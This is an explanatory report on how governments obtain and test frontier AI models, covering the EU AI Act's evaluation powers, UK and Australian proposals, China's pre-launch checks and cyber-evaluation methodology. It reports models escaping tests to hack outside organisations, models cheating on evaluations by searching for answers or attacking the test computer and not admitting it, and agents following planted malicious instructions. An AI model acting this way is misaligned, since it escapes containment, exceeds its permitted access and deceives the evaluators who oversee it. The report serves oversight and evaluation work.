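The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners, and it thought it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies".

The security reason has some merit. A model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers, and each additional organisation that holds an unprotected version creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. But a testing institute poses less risk than a group of customers, because it needs the model only briefly and under controlled conditions. The administration did not publicly claim that AISI was insecure. If nationality was the real reason, AISI could not satisfy the White House by improving its physical or computer security.

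The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. Events in October supported this. Governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. When both countries run the same software, a flaw that a British tester finds is usually an American problem too. The reply shows that Britain needs to test the models, but the White House could accept that and still insist on testing them first.

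The request was apparently not a legal order, but the companies had a practical reason to comply. Three months earlier, the administration had used export controls to block Anthropic's foreign customers from using its best models.

### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, repeated the report and said that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to questions. Reuters took the change as a sign that the administration was becoming less opposed to international work on AI safety.

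Narayan said in London the next day that Britain had worked closely with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan himself had lobbied for the change, and *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) repeated this.

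In the speech, Narayan, a named official, said that AISI has access. This is not quite an official account of a reversal, because "retain" implies that Britain never lost access. Ministers had confirmed a loss only in the case of Mythos 5.1. The evidence for both the American request and its reversal comes from press reports.

The speech also did not make clear which models AISI had received. Narayan said that its scientists were evaluating "the latest generation of models" but named only Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

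Better evidence for OpenAI came later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. AISI had used versions without cyber safeguards to attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in 5 hours and 18 minutes, on a test that AISI had expected to use for months. AISI shared the result with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before his public warning about AI on 30 November. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Britain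 would have had this warning later, or not at all, if AISI had been limited to the public version with its safeguards on.

There is less public evidence about Anthropic. AISI's post of 23 October discussed Mythos 5, but AISI had access to that model before the dispute began. That month the government also promised AISI another £120 million, which will pay for more testing but gives it no stronger claim to test a model that a developer or the White House wants to withhold.

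### How long the interruption lasted

Politico reported the request on 24 September, and the Telegraph reported its withdrawal 17 days later. The interruption could have been longer or shorter than that, because the White House must have made the request before Politico reported it and may have dropped it some time before the Telegraph found out.

The gap for Mythos 5.1 was separate and longer. It had begun by 1 September, when Anthropic released the model, and arguably some weeks earlier, when AISI would normally have been testing it. If AISI received the model on the day of Narayan's speech, the gap after release was 41 days. But Narayan did not name Mythos 5.1, and AISI's list of posts up to 26 October contains no test of it, so it is not established when, or whether, AISI received the model.

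### What a home-first rule does to the timetable

A rule that the home government reviews a model first can exclude a foreign tester even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the American review takes the full 30 days allowed under the executive order and a foreign institute needs 14 days, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Arrangement | American review | Foreign test | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other, developer waits | Days 1–30 | Days 31–44 | After day 44 |
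| One after the other, developer does not wait | Days 1–30 | Days 31–44 | After day 30, with the foreign test unfinished |
| In parallel | Days 1–30 | Days 1–14 | After day 30 |

Fourteen days is, if anything, a little short for a test. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, on 13 November. If a foreign test had to wait for a full American review, an 18-day test would end on day 48, and one lasting the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, or about four weeks, would end around day 58.

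A strict home-first rule would most likely lead to the second arrangement, because a developer in a competitive market has good reason not to wait. The foreign institute then finds problems in a model that people are already using. Even if the developer waits, any repair it makes after the foreign test changes a model that the American reviewers have already assessed, and they may want to look again. Parallel testing avoids both difficulties. In the example, the developer would have 16 days to fix what the foreign testers found while the American review was still under way.

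Parallel testing gives up the head start that the White House wanted. A staggered schedule could preserve part of it. If the foreign test began on day 17, American officials would have the model to themselves for 16 days, and both tests would still end on day 30. The two governments could also schedule the foreign test after the American review, while only trusted partners have the model, which need not delay the public release. Either solution requires the developer to hand over the model on an agreed date, and AISI's voluntary agreements give it no power to insist on one.

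## Access by law and by download

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer open a model for testing and to fine it for refusing. Britain has to request that kind of access, though both Britain and Australia are considering laws of their own. China already requires checks before a chatbot is released to the public. Any government can test a model without asking permission if the developer has published its weights.

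### What the EU's AI Act allows

Article 2 of the AI Act, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for providers of these models, and it does so through its AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*.

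The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. These developers must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control among the risks. The American review under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities.

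Under the Act, a developer can release a model without a licence and without first submitting it to the AI Office. The Office intervenes when it has a reason to.

### An evaluation from trigger to outcome

No evaluation under these powers is publicly known, but the legal texts describe how one would run. Suppose an American company sells a frontier model in Europe and researchers find signs that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The Commission's scientific panel could send the AI Office a formal warning, which the Act calls a qualified alert. The panel has 60 independent experts who serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Companies that build products on the model could also complain through the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

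The AI Office would probably begin by requesting information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can request the technical documents the developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives two grounds for evaluating the model itself. The Office can do so to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, but only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel, without requesting documents first. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. In the example, the Office could use the second ground and move fairly quickly.

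The Commission would then issue a decision demanding access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the decision can cover the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and anything the developer's own employees can use. This amounts to white-box access, the deepest level in the scheme that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Hungary's proposal would also place EU teams permanently inside companies. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off any logs of the evaluators' work. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in those logs and train the model to pass.

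The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, choosing them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in the previous 12 months, but the rule does not ban such contracts outright. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. The firms with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the developers, so the Commission will have to choose between independence and experience case by case.

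If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

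The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must act within five years of the conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

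In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. In other cases the rules set no deadline for the whole process. Consulting the Board, drafting the decision and arranging access would take time before testing could start, so a developer could release its model long before the AI Office had a result.

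### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026 to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but did not name them. Arab48 noted that a request does not imply a breach. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

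The Commission has paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating them. According to Constantin, who relayed the Euronews story without verifying it, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

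On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the Commission could still open an investigation. The "investigation" reported in October was therefore probably an exchange of questions and answers, without formal proceedings.

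According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. No fine for this is publicly known. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called information requests a necessary first step but said they were not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

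Staffing may explain some of the caution. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission has since added 38 people to the Office, though some may not work on frontier models. AISI, which has no legal powers, has more than 100 technical staff.

The EU gained access to Anthropic's Mythos by negotiation. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, and months of argument followed over its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. The American restrictions on foreign users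 in June further complicated the talks.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the model to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had also released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. OpenAI had been quicker to give access, and ENISA already had its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

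The Commission's new powers had been in force for more than five weeks when ENISA's access became public. They may have encouraged Anthropic to reach an agreement, but the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a legal demand, so the episode is better evidence of how the EU negotiates than of how the Act works.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

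The summer's incidents took place during tests, before the developers had put some of the models on sale. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, citing OpenAI's technical report, that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. Because that model was internal-only, it is uncertain whether the AI Act applied to it.

The case against the Commission rests on the Act's wording. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market". Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act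 part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the recital and links it to the exemption. Article 2(8) also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. An escaped model acts in the real world, but its developer did not plan a real-world test, so this exception may not help the Commission much.

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties last for a model's "entire lifecycle", from the main pre-training run until the developer retires the model. This reading is strongest for a model that the developer later sells. Under Recital 97, the research exclusion does not remove the duty to comply once a model goes on the market, so the Commission can reasonably ask then how the developer contained the model during development.

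It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Andrš argues that it may. Recital 97 partly supports her, because it exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to build its commercial ones might not qualify for this exemption. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles, and there are no reported court rulings on the question.

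Even if the Commission is right, its strongest sanction, a market ban, is poorly suited to these incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a developer threatened with a ban can say it has shut the model down and is using another one. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission already has the legal powers and mainly needs the staff and political backing to use them.

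### Proposals in Australia and Britain

On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and three ministers said they would legislate duties for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep up security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the duties with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

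The announcement does not specify what "independent evaluation" would involve. If a company could satisfy the law by hiring a private evaluator, the Australian institute might still have no access of its own. A parliamentary committee had also recommended limiting how the government can use information that companies voluntarily disclose about an incident, so that they have less reason to hide it. The announcement does not mention this protection, although the government has agreed to explore it.

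In October the British government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. The power would reach foreign developers through the companies they supply. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. This route seems poorly suited to testing before release, when no British company is using the model yet.

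Smith objects to how the government introduced the clause, which she expected Parliament to debate properly on only one day, 26 October. She also worries that more regulation would delay British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no comparable AI law, so such regulation can explain at most part of the EU figure.

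In its report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

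The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, according to the legal society SCL. Separating testing from punishment would help AISI, because developers might share less with testers who could also fine them. It would also avoid the concentration of roles in the NSA director that Mingyan Liu criticised in the American review.

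| Proposal | Stage reached | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Australian duties for frontier AI companies | Government announcement, 10 November 2026 | Draft law, thresholds, size of penalties and start date |
| Clause for the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government amendment tabled in October 2026 | Not confirmed as law |
| Commons committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Recommendation to ministers, 18 November 2026 | Government's decision; the committee wants a bill in the next session |

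### China's checks before public launch

China has required checks before launch since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms.

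China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024. The company can do the work itself or hire someone else. The test bank must have at least 2,000 questions, and reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of those answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025.

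TC260-003 lists 31 risks, most of which concern what a chatbot might say. They include content that threatens the state or offends "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of privacy. The document also tells companies to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these most severe risks. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore pass the numerical tests if its answers were acceptable. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated to a second version in September 2025, discusses such dangers at more length, but it is non-binding guidance.

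The 2023 measures also do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they miss the period of internal use, as the EU's rules may do. Foreign governments learn little from the Chinese process either, because the authorities publish lists of registered services but not the assessment results.

### Testing by download

Foreign governments can test many Chinese models themselves, without China's test results or the developer's permission. The tester downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, with full white-box access. The developer cannot see the questions, limit the number of attempts or secretly change the model during testing. In these respects, a tester has more freedom with an open Chinese model than AISI usually has with a closed American one.

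The American centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. The figures are too old to describe DeepSeek's current models, and the centre's duty to promote American industry is a reason to read its comparisons with care. But other researchers can repeat the DeepSeek half of such a test because they can download the same weights, whereas they cannot repeat an evaluation of an unreleased closed model.

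AISI relied on the same freedom when it measured the gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities between Chinese open-weight models and closed ones. Such measurements help governments estimate when a dangerous skill will become available to anyone with enough computing power. If the gap stays the same and AISI finds a new hacking ability in a closed American model, defenders may have only about half a year before an open model matches it.

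Testers can download a model only once its developer has published it, and by then everyone else can download it too. Their findings can still help organisations defend themselves or decide whether to use the model. The findings can also lead the developer to improve the next version, but the developer cannot repair or recall copies people have already made. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for such irreversible releases among its ten gaps.

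Downloading a model's weights also does not give a tester the developer's records. A tester may find that the model can explain how to make a toxin without learning which training data gave it this ability, what the developer's own tests found, or whether the company is using a stronger model internally. The EU's AI Office can download an open model and then demand these records under Article 91 of the AI Act, because an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act.

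### Companies beyond the reach of the law

A legal right to records or weights works only if the company has something to lose by refusing. The AI Act requires most foreign developers to appoint an EU representative, who must answer the Commission's requests, before placing a model on the EU market. But the representative may be a small office or a law firm with no copy of the model. If the weights, servers and engineers are all abroad, evaluating a closed model still requires the company's cooperation.

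Fines work best against companies with European customers, bank accounts or subsidiaries. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to European businesses and would risk that income by ignoring the Commission. A Chinese laboratory that releases its weights for free and earns its money at home would risk much less. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model from the EU market, but people could keep using their copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recognised a similar problem for Britain, whose jurisdiction does not extend to the American and Chinese companies that build most of the advanced models.

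The law may not apply if a developer keeps a model out of the country. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market and that the Commission had no right to test it. Australia's proposed duties would likewise cover companies that want to operate in Australia. A developer can threaten to leave a market during negotiations, and any such law gives it a legal reason to consider leaving.

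A developer's home government can also block access. If the Commission demanded access to an Anthropic model under Article 92 during a ban on foreign users like the one in June 2026, Anthropic would have to break American law or risk a European fine. It would most likely risk the fine, because most of its staff and computers are in the United States, where officials can enforce their orders directly.

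## How a test is run and why two institutes can disagree

A tester with access to a model still has to make many choices that affect the verdict, from which risk to examine to how to count a success. Two competent institutes can choose differently and reach different conclusions about the same model. The cyber tests that AISI published in 2026 are useful examples because AISI described many of its choices alongside the scores.

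### Choosing a risk and a threshold

Evaluators first choose a risk to test for, and the result applies only to that risk. AISI's work covers cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, among others, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research into more than 30 frontier systems.

AISI uses two types of test for cyber risks. A narrow task requires a specific skill, such as exploiting a weakness in a program to reach a hidden string of characters. A cyber range is a simulated network that an AI agent has to attack through a long chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint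 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The tester also needs a threshold, the result at which a model becomes a cause for concern. If one completed attack is enough, both models cross it, and so does Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished one run in ten. Only Mythos Preview crosses the threshold if a model must succeed in more than half its runs. Requiring only one completion is more cautious, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of threshold the American security agencies apply, because their benchmarks are classified.

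A statistic can also depend on a threshold that is easy to overlook. AISI reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. Its horizon would have been longer if AISI had required only 50 per cent.

### Obtaining a version and building the tasks

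Two institutes that test "Mythos Preview" a few weeks apart may be testing different checkpoints, because a model's name does not identify the exact version. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described tests of an earlier checkpoint, which finished the cyber range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs but could not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

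With open-weight models, the tester decides which version to run. CAISI, the American centre, downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that it chose this version because Z.ai, the developer, seemed to serve it to its own users. Compression can reduce a model's ability, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

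The tasks determine what a success means. AISI's range The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that AISI built deliberately. Finishing it therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access. An institute that added defenders would probably record fewer successes for the same model. Later in the year, AISI removed one of these simplifications when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a network with no planted way in.

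Estimates of difficulty are another source of error. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so a few unusually easy or hard tasks could noticeably change the time horizons of the best models.

### Bringing out the ability

Testers use prompts, tools and computing power to bring out as much of a model's ability as they can, which is called elicitation. Small differences in elicitation affect the score. CAISI used a special answer format from Z.ai on its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower. The tester also chooses the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act repeatedly towards a goal. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks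 the likely reasons are its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

The budget, which testers usually measure in tokens, can greatly affect the results. AISI limited each attempt at a narrow task to 2.5 million tokens, and under that limit GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks and warned that a low score may reflect the test's set-up rather than the model's ability. The Decoder reported, in *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, that extra computing time raised success rates by up to 25 per cent. Newer models gained the most, so a low limit on computing time can also make progress look slower than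 it is.

AISI still has a reason to keep the low limit, because without it the best models succeed so often on the narrow tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A fixed limit suits comparisons between models over time, but a test of how dangerous a model is should allow as much computing power as a determined attacker could afford. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. METR (2026) sensibly proposes that reports give a raw score if extra spending barely changes it, and otherwise use a measure that takes spending into account.

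### Scoring the runs

The simplest score counts the runs in which the model completes the whole attack. Counting the steps completed in each run gives more information. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. A pass-or-fail score would have given Opus 4.6 zero, the same as a model that could not complete the first step. However, a model that usually stops just before the goal can have a high average without being able to complete the attack.

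Testers also have to check how a model got its result. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI examined sometimes broke the rules of the cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gave rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, most of which may have failed, and AISI's automated monitor probably missed some.

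A tester who counts an answer the model got by cheating as a success will overstate the model's ability. AISI staff read the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) before publishing a capability result, and as far as AISI knows, no published score includes successful cheating. Asking models whether they cheated is a poor substitute because they did not reliably admit it. According to AISI, cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

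Faults in the test can make a score too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found runs in which the model refused the task or the tools failed. Such a run counts as a failure unless someone notices the problem, so an institute with less time to read transcripts may report a lower score for the same model.

### What ten runs can establish

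The same model may succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same network. Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 runs are therefore only an estimate of its success rate over a very large number of runs.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the experiment many times, at least 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The "exact" method, which suits small samples, works directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. If the true rate were about 26 per cent, six or more successes in ten runs would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were about 88 per cent, six or fewer would be equally rare. Mythos Preview's six successes therefore give an interval of about 26 to 88 per cent, and GPT-5.5's three successes give one of about 7 to 65 per cent.

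The two intervals overlap widely, but that alone does not show whether the models differ. Fisher's exact test compares the two models' results directly. It assumes that the models are equally good, in which case the nine successes could have fallen on any nine of the 20 runs with equal probability. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20, and 62,120 of them split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three, so the p-value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. The test is two-sided because it counts uneven splits in favour of either model.

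Two equally good models would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real, and the p-value here is 0.37, so ten runs of each model are not enough to rank them. That p-value does not show that the models are equal, and it is not the probability that they are.

Other evidence does favour Mythos Preview, which was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. Its earlier checkpoint finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs and its newer one in six, but chance could easily explain that improvement too. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

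Ten runs can reveal a large difference. One of the leading American models finished The Last Ones in seven of ten runs and Kimi K3 in one of ten, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. Smaller differences need more runs. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had kept their success rates over 40 runs each, with 24 and 12 successes, the p-value would have fallen to about 0.01.

Forty runs are affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400. Newer models may cost more, but a tester with only a week or two before release is likely to run out of time before money. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that saves some time and money by continuing only the tests whose results are still uncertain.

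Small samples are most misleading when a model fails every time. After ten failures in ten runs, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate still extends to about 31 per cent. A government could conclude that a model cannot carry out an attack when it would succeed one time in five.

### Judging the safeguards and writing the report

CAISI measured the hacking ability of American models with their outer filters switched off and tested safeguards separately, on the versions the public could use. If one institute tests with the filters on and another with them off, they may report very different scores, and both may be correct.

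The wording of a request also affects how strong a model's safeguards appear. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of CAISI's ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Depending on which test it ran, an institute could have called the safeguards fairly strong or almost useless. The second result is more worrying because a skilled attacker doesn't need to state a criminal purpose. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals altogether.

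Testers have to decide how to handle refusals in a capability test. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks, and AISI overcame this by asking again a few times. A stricter tester might have recorded each refusal as a failure and concluded that the model was less capable.

A good report states the model version, budget, number of runs and state of the safeguards, so readers can see which choices affected the score. AISI and CAISI included most of this information in their 2026 reports. Officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing model assessments, but its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are dated July, so the halt either was not immediate or did not cover Chinese models.

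### When two institutes test the same model

The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, which avoided conflicting verdicts. When institutes test separately, outsiders can compare their methods, as became possible in 2026 with two Chinese open-weight models.

CAISI and AISI largely agreed on GLM-5.2. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier, and AISI reached the same conclusion with its own set of 70 narrow tasks. Because the tasks differed, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. However, on The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The type of test therefore mattered more than which institute ran it. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges, and it could not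 tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro look further apart. The developer's figures put it two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI (2026) put it at eight.

| Tester | Test | Result for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Head start of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
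| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

AISI and CAISI differed mostly because they asked different questions. AISI measured only hacking, while CAISI averaged results across five fields, including mathematics and natural science. The two institutes did not contradict each other, though someone who read only the headlines might think the British were more impressed by DeepSeek. Their token limits also differed, with CAISI allowing 1 million tokens, by its own weighting, on its hacking benchmark and AISI allowing 2.5 million.

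DeepSeek and CAISI disagree. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and a developer has an obvious interest in choosing ones its model does well on. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones DeepSeek did well on, but it could still have chosen a set that favoured American models.

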